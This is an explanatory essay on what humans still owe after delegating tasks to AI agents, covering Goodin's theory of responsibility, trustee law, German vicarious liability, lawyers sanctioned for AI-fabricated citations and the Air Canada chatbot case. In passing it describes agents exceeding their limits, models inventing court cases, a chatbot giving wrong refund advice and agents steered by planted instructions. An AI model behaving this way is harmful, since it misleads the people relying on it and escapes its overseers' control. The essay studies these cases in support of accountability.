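# What humans still owe after delegating a task to an AI agent

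## Goodin on what a person still owes after delegating a task

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions to pursue a goal. It plans the steps, uses tools such as a browser or an email account, and continues without asking permission each time. People and firms give agents work that a person used to do, such as sorting letters or renewing prescriptions.

The *delegator* is whoever first had responsibility for a task and then hands it to someone or something else. Most disputes about AI agents also involve a *developer*, the organisation that builds or trains the system, and an *operator*, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work (the "deployer" in EU law). The delegator is often also the operator, as when a clinic uses an agent to renew prescriptions.

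A person who delegates a task plausibly keeps three *residual duties*. The *selection duty* is to choose a delegate fit for the task and set its terms. The *supervision duty* is to check from time to time that the delegate is still working as expected. The *correction duty* is to change, stop or replace a delegate that is failing, and to repair and report what went wrong. People disagree about how much these duties demand, and disagree more about what a delegator still owes if they met all three and the agent did harm anyway.

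Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the head of a research group who lets an agent run her professional mail. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she might as well answer the mail herself. But the agent might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or turn down so many meetings that a student quietly drops out of supervision. She would have done neither of these things herself, but she did give the agent more than the labour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people instruct agents in vague everyday language, and so hand over both the task and considerable authority over how to do it. Does she owe the manuscript's author, or the student, anything more than sympathy?

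### An action or a result

Much of the apparatus for answering that comes from an essay about dogs, soldiers and policemen. Robert Goodin (1995), in *Responsibilities*, compared the duties of one kind of ethics with the responsibilities of another. (The essay dates from 1986; Goodin, a political philosopher, reprinted it as chapter 5 of his book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*.) Deontologists, who hold that morality requires certain acts whatever their results, speak of duties. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, speak of responsibilities. Both notions, he argued, have the same form:

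*A ought to see to it that X.*

Duties and responsibilities both require an agent, A, to see to it that some state of affairs, X, comes about. In a duty, X is A's own action, so A ought to do, or refrain from doing, some particular thing. In a responsibility, X is a result, and A can choose how to bring it about. Suppose A has to see to it that "the dog is fed". A can fill the bowl himself, B can do it, or the dog may even find dinner in the neighbours' garbage. X comes about in each case. Goodin remarks that the passive voice in "is fed" is significant, since the outcome matters and the activity behind it does not.

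This difference determines which tasks a person can delegate at all. Sometimes only one course of action will bring X about, and then A has to take it, but only as long as no alternative exists. Goodin sees nothing wrong, and perhaps much right, in A's looking for one. With a genuine duty, looking for a way not to perform the action is plain evasion. So before asking how well a delegator watched her agent, we have to ask whether the task was hers to delegate. If the head of the group owes her student an hour of her own time, no agent can give it for her. But if she owes it to him that someone supervises him well, an agent can arrange that.

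Goodin does not discuss delegation by name in these chapters. His nearest term is "supervisory responsibilities", which are responsibilities for other people's conduct. For example, a commander has to see to it that his troops attack as instructed, and a policeman has to see to it that people refrain from crime. Goodin also separates two senses of responsibility that people debating AI often confuse. *Task-responsibility* is being charged with seeing to it that a certain result comes about. *Blame-responsibility* is deserving credit or blame for what one has done or failed to do. He thinks task-responsibility comes first and blame follows from how people performed their tasks.

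A person can also meet a responsibility in part, whereas she either performs a duty or doesn't. This difference matters for machines that work in bulk. If most of the week's mail goes to the right place but one student's request gets lost, the head of the group has largely met her responsibility for the mail. If she had promised to answer that student personally, she would have broken the promise.

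### What "seeing to it" takes

A must have *seen to it* that the dog eats, which takes more than the dog ending up fed. Goodin gives three minimum requirements for seeing to it. They correspond to the three residual duties, as the table shows for the mail agent.

| Minimum requirement | Residual duty | For the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy yourself that some process is at work that will bring X about | Selection | Try the agent on old mail first; list what it may never forward |
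| Check from time to time that the process is still at work and performing as expected | Supervision | Read through a week of declined meetings |
| Alter or replace the process when it no longer seems likely to bring X about | Correction | Rewrite the instructions, or take the account back |

Goodin was not writing about AI agents, so applying this list to them extends his account. The extension is small in one respect, because A relies on what Goodin calls a "process (mechanism or activity)", which need not be a person. None of the three requirements depends on whether the thing doing the work understands the task or deserves blame for doing it badly.

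Other parts of Goodin's account fit AI delegation less closely. "Satisfy yourself that some process is at work" is a weaker demand than choosing a delegate, because A may find that a process is already running and leave it alone. Someone who sets up an AI agent has created the process, so they can hardly do the same. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person who picks an agent without taking reasonable precautions can face liability for negligent selection. If the AI agent then picks other agents for parts of the job, the paper predicts that the complaint against the human will become negligent supervision.

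The phrase "from time to time" is helpful because it asks for supervision without constant watching. Baum and colleagues think constant watching would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and people do it badly in any case, since their attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. They want the overseer to shift her effort to the periods before and after the agent acts. Beforehand she writes down purposes, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the record for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as the student's vanishing meetings, and revises the instructions. They also conclude that a system nobody can oversee properly should not be deployed yet. That seems to follow from Goodin's list too, since a person who cannot find out whether a process works cannot satisfy herself that it does.

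Goodin's list supports only half of the duty of correction. Altering or replacing the process can prevent Fido from missing future meals, but it doesn't make up for the one he already missed. The other half of the duty, repairing and reporting, rests on Adams (2014), *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. Its main example is Ed, a builder who contracts to finish a college dormitory by 15 August, works prudently throughout, and misses the date because of an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather. Although Ed has done nothing wrong, he still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and depending on the contract he may have to accept less money. Adams treats such obligations as an extension of the responsibility Ed had all along to get the building up.

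### Two ways to fail

Goodin notes that ordinary English has two different complaints about people who fall short. We say that someone "has failed to discharge his responsibilities" if the result did not come about. The much graver complaint is that he is "irresponsible", which means he never took the three steps, and it applies even if luck brings the result about. A man who never checked whether Fido was hungry cannot claim to have discharged his responsibility just because the dog happens to be full.

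Careful supervision therefore answers only the graver charge, irresponsibility. Suppose the head of the group tested her agent, read its logs every Friday and fixed what she found, but the manuscript still got out between checks. She can fully answer anyone who calls her irresponsible, but she has no answer to the author's complaint that his work was supposed to stay confidential and did not, because he was relying on her for confidentiality rather than diligence. Conversely, an operator who leaves an agent unwatched is already irresponsible, even if by luck it has caused no trouble for a year.

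Baum and colleagues would describe the unlucky Wednesday a little differently, though on their account too, taking care does not end what a person owes. They take the obligation to be the work of specifying, inspecting and revising, so a person who does that work well has met it, whatever happens next. But they add what they call strict moral answerability, which means she must still answer to those the agent harmed, regardless of fault, because she had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

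Adams defends holding people responsible for outcomes, though this can seem unfair because outcomes depend on luck. He argues that people need to count on each other for results, and that "I'll do my best" is no more than half a promise. He also ties responsibility to freedom. Ed picks his own subcontractors and suppliers, and others can tolerate the risk in those choices because he will bear part of the loss if things go badly. He also stands to profit. An operator that saves wages by letting an agent run unattended is in much the same position. The argument is weaker for someone who has little control over the agent and nothing to gain from it. Adams makes a similar point about contracts, where Ed could reasonably object to bearing the losses if he had no fair chance of a profit. An employee whose job is to watch her firm's agent may have the same objection.

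### Why shares need not add up to one

Delegation also increases the number of people involved. Chapter 6 of Goodin's book, "Distributing credit and blame", argues against the idea that each new person takes a share of the responsibility and leaves less for the rest.

Suppose C hires a gunman, B, to kill A. B is no less responsible for the death than a killer acting on his own initiative would be, so B bears one whole share of responsibility. C surely bears some as well, so the two shares add up to more than one. Goodin gives two reasons for this. Someone whose act was sufficient for an outcome is fully responsible, whoever else took part. Someone whose act was necessary is not excused, or not fully, by the need for others to contribute, even if their contributions came later or were larger.

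In the buck-passing case, a firm uses a production process that will bring quick profits and harm people later. It takes the profits and declares bankruptcy just as the costs begin to arrive, confident that the government will clean up, but the government does not. Goodin holds the firm fully responsible for the harm, even though it expected the government to step in, and holds the government at least partly responsible.

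Shares of responsibility can also add up to less than one. Suppose two drivers collide in unusually heavy fog, one with slightly bald tyres and the other with slightly weak eyesight, both within legal limits. Their failings were neither necessary for the crash nor enough to cause it, so chance accounts for much of the responsibility. This creates a problem when somebody has to pay for damage. If ten hikers are each one-hundredth responsible for $100 of damage to an embankment, billing them by their shares brings in $10 and leaves the $90 attributed to chance unpaid.

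Payments must add up to the damage, even if shares of responsibility don't add up to one. Ten yachtsmen who are each fully responsible for $100 of damage to a jetty cannot each owe the owner $100, because he lost only $100. Goodin concludes that shares of responsibility only set limits on what each person pays. If *r* is a person's share and *D* the damage, that person should pay at most *r × D* when the shares total more than one, and at least *r × D* when they total less. Within those limits, society can divide the bill on other grounds, such as who can best afford it, and a yachtsman who escapes paying remains as responsible as before.

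Goodin rejects dividing the bill in proportion to each person's share. Under a proportional rule, each additional culprit reduces what the others owe. If one of the ten yachtsmen were a computer program with an equal share, the owner would lose $10, because the program has no bank account. Under Goodin's limits, the owner could recover the full $100 from the nine humans. The program is not part of Goodin's example, but adding it shows how naming an AI as another responsible party could cost a victim money if the bill is divided proportionally.

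### Can an AI hold one of the shares?

The argument so far has a gap, because everyone in these examples can take blame, including the gunman and a government. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the usual view that only persons can have duties and answer for them, and that personhood goes with free will and conscious experience. So we can't safely conclude that an AI agent takes nothing away from its operator's guilt just because a hired gunman takes nothing away from his employer's.

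If C had set a machine to do the shooting, C would still be responsible because of what C did, but the surplus would disappear. With two humans involved, the victim's family has two people to pursue. With a human and a machine, it has one, whose share may fall short of the whole. An operator will then be inclined to describe the agent's failure as bad luck for which nobody is responsible. By Goodin's test, people answer for the outcomes that would characteristically follow from their own faulty performance, but not for flukes that go far beyond those. If an operator knows how often an agent misdirects mail, those errors are not bad luck, and arguably they aren't if the operator never bothered to measure the error rate either. A failure that no reasonable test would have caught is much closer to bad luck. Goodin's account of blame offers the victim little in that case, so the victim has to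 rely on Adams's no-fault debts of explanation and repair.

It is still useful to be able to say that an agent failed at its job, and a thinner notion of duty is enough for that. People have duties that come with a position: in the example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses, the doctor answers for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. Call these *role duties*. The working assumption is that an AI can hold a role duty in the sense that somebody has assigned it a task together with the standards for doing it. If a clinic gives an agent the job of renewing prescriptions, and the job includes checking for drug interactions, then an agent that skips the check has breached its role duty. Nothing follows about whether it is conscious, deserves blame or could pay damages. (Whether the law should go further and give AI agents duties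 of their own is a separate proposal.)

Goodin would probably object to giving machines role duties. In chapter 7, which shares its title with his 1987 article *Apportioning responsibilities*, he writes that assigning people tasks makes no sense unless they will also have to account for how they perform them. This objection is serious if no one is responsible for the machine, but weaker if a responsible person or firm can account for what it does. That is a reason to keep the residual duties with humans.

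Much writing on AI agents describes delegation differently from Goodin. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) agrees that responsibility passes to the delegate in traditional delegation between humans, but holds that delegating to a program is one-sided, because a program cannot refuse a task and so cannot accept one. On Goodin's account, responsibility is not transferred even between humans. When A delegates to B, B acquires a task, but A still has to see to it that X.

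### Three liability shields

A *liability shield* is an arrangement or argument that lets someone avoid answering for harm when they should. Delegating tasks to AI agents encourages at least three.

An operator may say "the AI did it", arguing that the operator owes nothing because the agent breached its role duty. Even if the agent did breach that duty, it doesn't follow that the operator owes nothing, just as hiring a gunman is no defence to murder. The excuse becomes more dangerous if a court or legislature treats the AI as a real party and divides liability proportionally.

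The defence **"I chose and watched it with care"** deserves more respect, because it is often true and does defeat the charge of irresponsibility. Whether it also defeats a claim for damages depends on the area of law, and under two doctrines it does not. *Vicarious liability* makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if he was not at fault. The standard case is an employer's liability for his employees. Goodin mentions vicarious liability only in a footnote, as an exception to the general rule that liability depends on having helped cause the harm. A *non-delegable duty* leaves its holder liable for proper performance even if he took care in delegating the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a council owed such a duty to a girl who suffered a severe brain injury during a swimming lesson. *Delegable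 duties*, in the Solicitors Journal, summarises the doctrine as requiring the holder both to be careful himself and to ensure that the work he delegates is done carefully. This requirement is close to Goodin's "see to it", but it also carries legal liability.

A developer blames the operator, or a firm blames the employee at the screen, by saying "the human supervisor should have caught it." This uses the supervisor's residual duties as an excuse. Even when the accusation is fair, it does not clear the accuser. Goodin gives the example of parents who neglect their child's spiritual welfare because they expect the godparents to see to it. The godparents do nothing either, and he holds both couples fully responsible.

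Goodin's theory does leave room for this shield, though. If blame follows assigned tasks, then whoever writes the job descriptions has some power to decide who gets blamed, and a firm can write "monitors the agent" into the contract of its most junior employee. Goodin allows that people deserve less blame the less clear their task was at the time, which protects an employee with vague instructions but not one with clear instructions that nobody could carry out. Her better defence is to apply the three requirements to her employer. A firm that assigns one person to monitor actions too fast to read has no good reason to believe that any process is in place to reveal errors, so the firm, rather than the employee, has been irresponsible.

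## Trustees and lawyers: when careful delegation is enough and when it is not

A trustee manages property on behalf of other people, the beneficiaries. In most US states, a trustee who delegates investing to a professional is not liable for that professional's mistakes if the trustee chose and monitored the professional with care. A lawyer who signs a court filing cannot use careful delegation as a defence. Lawmakers wrote both rules with human delegates in mind.

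### The careful trustee's release

Trustees did not always have this release. Under the American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law, they had to do whatever they could reasonably do themselves, and could never delegate the choice of investments. *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (Langbein, 1994) reports that trustees hired advisers anyway and went through the motions of deciding independently whether to follow the advice. If an investment went wrong, the parties argued over whether the trustee had exercised his own judgment, and neglected the more useful question of whether he had picked a good adviser. A Washington court held in 1927 that a trustee who delegated had to make good any loss, even one that nobody could trace to the delegation.

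Langbein, a law professor at Yale, was also the official drafter of the replacement, the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law for states to enact. Section 9 deals with delegation. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Rhode Island Uniform Prudent Investor Act* has the usual wording of its first two parts, and the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109* (1995), have the other two. ("Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or firm that acts for someone else.)

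- (a) The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, in setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and in periodically reviewing what the agent does.
- (b) The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with those terms.
- (c) A trustee who complies with (a) is not liable to the beneficiaries or the trust for the agent's decisions or actions.
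- (d) By accepting the delegation, the agent submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

Part (a) is close to Goodin's list of what it takes to see to something. Part (c) goes further than Goodin would. Suppose a trustee places a family's $1 million with a manager who has a good record, agrees on risk limits, and reads the reports every quarter. The manager ignores the limits and loses $200,000 between two reports. On Goodin's account, the trustee is not irresponsible, but she has failed to discharge her responsibility for the fund. Section 9 gives the beneficiaries no claim against her for that failure; in Langbein's phrase, the careful trustee "is not an insurer".

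The beneficiaries can tolerate this because of parts (b) and (d). The manager has breached a duty to the trust, and a local court can make him pay. They have exchanged one defendant for another, who probably knows more about investing and may well have more money. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) goes further to make this exchange fair. Before delegating, a fiduciary must inquire into the agent's experience, performance history, professional licensing, and errors and omissions cover (insurance against professional mistakes).

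The release has limits even with a human agent. A trustee may delegate only what a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate, and she may not delegate the whole trusteeship, since that would let her resign and install a successor without asking a court. Langbein also notes that a trustee may breach her duty by refusing to delegate, for example if she has no investment expertise but insists on picking the shares herself.

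### When nobody stands behind the agent

Suppose the trustee gives the same $1 million to an AI agent. She can still do most of what part (a) requires: test the agent on past market data, cap what it may buy, and read its trading record each quarter. In Kansas she would find a performance history but no licence and no insurance. The other parts are harder to apply. The agent may have a role duty to stay within its limits, but the trust has nobody to sue if it breaches that duty. Software also cannot accept a delegation or submit to a court. If part (c) still released the trustee, the beneficiaries would bear the $200,000 loss with no claim against anyone for the bad trade itself.

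That is probably the wrong way to read section 9. Parts (b) and (d) make sense only if the agent is someone who can owe a duty and appear in court, so an AI system is more naturally seen as a tool, and a trustee who uses it is doing her own investing. If the software puts the whole fund into one company's shares, a trustee who had delegated would need to show only that she chose and reviewed her delegate well, but a trustee investing with a tool would have to defend the purchase itself. She might still owe nothing if the purchase was reasonable but turned out badly, because the Act requires courts to judge a trustee's conduct without hindsight.

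A trustee who wants the release can easily get it by hiring an investment firm that itself uses AI. The firm accepts the delegation, owes the duty and can be sued, whatever software its staff use.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, the security researcher Dykstra (2026) gives a general account of why the switch from people to software matters. To the objection that organisations have always relied on colleagues whose minds nobody can inspect, he replies that human delegates come with arrangements that institutions took centuries to build. A colleague who signs off on a change can testify and can lose a licence, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless someone designs the system to assign responsibility. Dykstra adds that people work at a pace that meetings and audits can match, that outsiders can steer an agent with little effort by planting instructions in what it reads,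 and that people say "I don't know" while current AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds. These last three points bear on part (a) because they make it harder to review an agent well, and the point about responsibility bears on part (c).

Human agents are sometimes not worth suing either. A manager can go bankrupt, and section 9 still releases the careful trustee, so the release never guaranteed that beneficiaries would get their money back. But the manager had a licence and savings to lose while he was making decisions, which gave him a reason to be careful. Dykstra's wording also leaves room for a remedy, because people can deliberately assign responsibility for an agent. A legislature could extend the release to AI on the condition that an insured firm first accepts the agent's duties.

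### How German employers proved their way out

German law has dealt for more than a century with delegates who are legally liable but usually cannot pay. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code (English text from LawEuro, 2021), a principal who uses another person to perform a task must compensate third parties for damage that person unlawfully inflicts in carrying it out. The principal is not liable if he took reasonable care in selecting the person and, where applicable, in providing equipment or managing the work, or if the damage would have happened despite such care.

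Wicke (2012) explains in *Vicarious Liability* that the section presumes the employer was at fault in selection or supervision, but lets him disprove it. Most European systems make employers pay even when they were not at fault. The usual reason is that an employer gets more done by using other people, so he should bear the added risk to strangers. He can also insure against that risk and include the cost in his prices. This is much like Adams's argument that whoever stands to profit from a choice should bear part of the loss.

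*Tort Law*, a digest of cases from the University of Texas School of Law, includes a 1966 case in which the proof succeeded. A butcher's driver had hit a stationary vehicle, but the court did not hold the butcher liable because he had chosen and supervised the driver adequately. Covert inspections were unnecessary because the butcher or his representative often rode along. The proof failed in other cases. In 1956 a claimant slipped on a snowy path that a landlord had left to a 76-year-old tenant to sand. The landlord's manager was supposed to check it, but he had three blocks to look after, so the court found the supervision inadequate and the landlord liable. A bus company lost in 1969 because it had trained its driver but had not followed up with warnings and inspections.

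Large firms could avoid liability more easily. In *BGHZ 4, 1* (1951), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered an estate whose manager had sent a sixteen-year-old labourer to transport gasoline with a horse. The horse bolted and seriously injured someone. The appeal court held the owner liable because he had not made sure that the manager instructed the boy properly. The Bundesgerichtshof reversed the decision, reasoning that the owner of a large enterprise cannot select and supervise everyone, so he need only prove that he took care in selecting and supervising the manager. Critics had already complained that this allowed rich firms to escape liability while their managers could not afford to pay large damages. The court replied that the Code required this result.

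The owner must still organise the enterprise so that somebody supervises the work properly. If the organisation is defective, he is liable for his own negligence under section 823, the Code's general provision on wrongful harm. German courts have developed a good deal of law from duties of this kind. *Respondeat superior und Unternehmensdeliktsrecht* (Klappert, 2025) argues that section 831, taken literally, would hardly ever make a large firm pay, and that the courts' ways around it now produce almost strict liability. Klappert thinks the remaining gaps are unjust and wants a statute that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs without proof of fault.

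A firm with AI agents could try the estate owner's argument by appointing one careful human to run a hundred agents and then proving how carefully it had chosen that human. A duty of organisation is a good answer because it applies whether people or AI agents do the work. The firm has to show that it had some arrangement for finding and correcting the agents' errors, and one person with a hundred agents may be no better an arrangement than one manager with three snowy blocks. But if the organisation was sound and the agent still did harm, the firm has not breached this duty, and the victim is in the same position as the trust beneficiaries. The victim also cannot sue the agent, as they might have sued a German employee.

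### The act behind a signature

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer for a represented party to sign every filing in his own name, certifying that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer named LeFlore had signed papers alleging that his client's opponents forged the client's signature. The trial judge found the allegation baseless and insufficiently investigated, and ordered LeFlore's firm to pay $100,000, later making LeFlore himself responsible for half. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only the person who signed could be sanctioned. Justice Scalia wrote that the signer cannot leave it to "some trusted subordinate", or to a partner, to check that the paper is sound, because the signature means that he has applied his own judgment.

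The Court called this responsibility nondelegable, but in a stricter sense than in the case of the council and the swimming lesson, where someone else could do the work. A signing lawyer may delegate the research and drafting but must do the checking himself.

Goodin's distinction between responsibilities and duties explains why careful delegation is enough for the trustee but not for the lawyer. The trustee has a responsibility to see that the fund is prudently managed, and anyone competent can manage it. The lawyer has a duty to read the paper and judge it himself. If a brilliant colleague reads it in his place, the paper may be perfect, but the lawyer still has not done what he certified, so his care in choosing the colleague is no defence.

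A strictly personal duty can also shield the firm from liability. Pavelic & LeFlore paid nothing after the ruling. Justice Marshall, the only dissenter, argued that a firm facing sanctions would monitor its lawyers better, and that holding the firm responsible does not prevent holding the individual responsible too. The rulemakers adopted his position in 1993, and Rule 11 now makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances.

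### Lawyers who left the checking to software

Language models can invent convincing court decisions, complete with names and page numbers, and many lawyers have filed them. In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to look for precedents and got several that did not exist. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing, trusting him and reading none of the cases. The work had been delegated twice, first to a person and then to software, and the signer did not know about the software. Both lawyers kept defending the citations after their opponents failed to find the cases. The judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

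The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is ethics guidance rather than binding law, extends responsibility for generative AI to managers and supervisors. Lawyers who manage a firm should set clear policies on its use, and those who supervise others should make sure those people are trained to use it. English judges took a similar view in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). A junior barrister had put five non-existent cases into a housing claim, and the solicitors at a law centre did not catch them. One judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. A later court concluded that the barrister had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI without checking it, which she denied. It decided against contempt proceedings but referred her and the responsible solicitor to their regulators, and said the Bar's regulator should consider whether her supervisors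 had met their responsibilities. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such failures.

In December 2025, a court in Illinois sanctioned a partner and her law firm after several lawyers had each left the checking of a brief's citations to someone else. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the partner drafted part of the brief with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm told the court that it had investigated and traced the problem to one lawyer's failure to verify a citation. Opposing counsel then found fourteen places where cited cases did not support the brief's claims. The court ordered the partner to pay $10,000 and the firm $50,000. The firm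 could not put all the blame on her, even though she had plainly failed to check the cases and another court had already sanctioned her for the same thing.

*Flycatcher v. Affable* is an instructive 2026 ruling because the lawyer had a checking process. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the sixty cases did not exist. When Judge Failla of the federal court in Manhattan demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he proposed. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* quotes a passage in which he blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms".

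Judge Failla held that the lawyer would have violated Rule 11 even if she believed everything he said about his method, because he had submitted cases without reading them. His three rounds of review might have helped him if he had been a trustee monitoring an agent, but they could not replace reading the cases when he was the lawyer signing the filing. She entered default judgment against his client in February, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the other lawyer, who had reported the fake cases.

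Two facts limit what the severity of the sanction shows. First, Judge Failla raised sanctions on her own initiative, which required her to find bad faith, and she found it largely because the lawyer kept filing false citations after her warnings. Bad faith would have been harder to find in a single careless brief. Second, the default judgment also fell on the client, who had delegated the lawsuit to a professional and is now left to pursue him for the loss. Judge Failla wrote that she does not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing.

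Other lawyers have also failed to defend themselves by pointing to a careful process. One told a New York court in 2026 that she had followed a "structured and diligent process" and checked citations by hand, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge concluded that she could not have checked them by hand, because doing so would have exposed the fabricated cases at once, and sanctioned her $2,500. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. He had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

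### Does checking everything defeat the purpose?

A lawyer who has to read every case anyway may wonder what he gained by using AI. Langbein made the same complaint about the old trust rule, which forced trustees to review their advisers' recommendations independently. This produced what he called "makework", and the beneficiaries paid twice for one decision.

The complaint seems weak at present for legal citations. It takes a minute or so to discover that a case does not exist. Reading a real one takes longer, but the lawyer still saves the time he would have spent searching and drafting. If he skips the check, the opposing lawyers and the judge have to do it, so part of the time he saves is work he has passed to them. A New York judge quoted by The Straits Times objected in January to this waste of their time and money.

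A lawyer who checks only a sample of citations can easily miss a fake if the brief contains very few. In *Flycatcher*, where fourteen of sixty citations were fake, checking ten at random would have turned up at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. But lead counsel in Illinois claimed that his brief contained just one false citation, and ten random checks would miss a single fake among its 58 citations 83 per cent of the time. Sampling is a good way for a trustee to learn in a quarterly review whether a process works, but a poor way for a lawyer to certify that a particular brief is sound.

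The same lawyer may be in the trustee's position for other work. Opinion 512 gives the example of using AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, he does not necessarily have to reread every contract. The client mainly wants reliable summaries, and nobody has asked the lawyer to certify that he read all the contracts himself.

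Langbein's complaint is strongest where the checker knows less than the delegate. An ordinary trustee second-guessing a professional's share picks adds expense and little protection, but a lawyer is still well placed to spot a made-up case. If software became much better than lawyers at verifying citations, the lawyer's personal check might become a ritual, as the trustee's did, and courts would have a reason to accept a well-chosen checking tool instead. (Agents that act too fast for anyone to check raise a different problem.) But trust law could release careful trustees from liability because it gave beneficiaries somebody else to sue. Courts that released careful lawyers would have to do the same for the lawyers' opponents, perhaps by making the law firm or the tool's supplier pay for whatever the tool missed.

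## Air Canada's chatbot, California's AB 316 and suppliers' terms of service

Rule 11 makes it easy to tell who answers for a court filing, because a lawyer has signed it, but nobody signs what a company's chatbot tells a customer. California bars a company from defending itself in civil court by blaming the software for a chatbot's bad advice. But a company rarely needs that defense if it can show that it was careful, or if a contract has already passed the loss to someone else.

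### The chatbot that promised a late refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

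Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The case became famous because the separate-entity phrase was attributed to Air Canada. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's ban, quotes a BBC report that makes this mistake. Taken literally, Air Canada's actual argument went further than the phrase, since it would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers.

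Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is more reliable than another, or should have to check them against each other. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

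Air Canada most clearly breached its supervision duty. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and anyone who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have seen the contradiction. The airline may also have breached its selection duty, but it did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. It met only half of its correction duty, because it noted the fault for repair but did not compensate the passenger. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company head who did better when his sales software quoted wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

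Being able to ask a person might not have helped Moffatt. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the first day and learned roughly how much the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that anyone mentioned late claims. From January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to offer Californian customers human help on request and try to provide it within 15 minutes, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). This will help customers who already suspect that a chatbot is wrong, but Moffatt had no reason to suspect an error.

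The ruling is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision and that neither side had a lawyer argue the point. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada's chatbot may have been such a tool. The decision also leaves two defenses open to a careful company. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and Air Canada offered no good evidence of care. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the airline's standard conditions, but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they would have protected it.

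### What AB 316 bans, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has three clauses.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives examples ranging from search engines to the most advanced models. A chatbot that only looks up scripted answers might fall outside the definition, but its operator could hardly claim that the chatbot had acted on its own.

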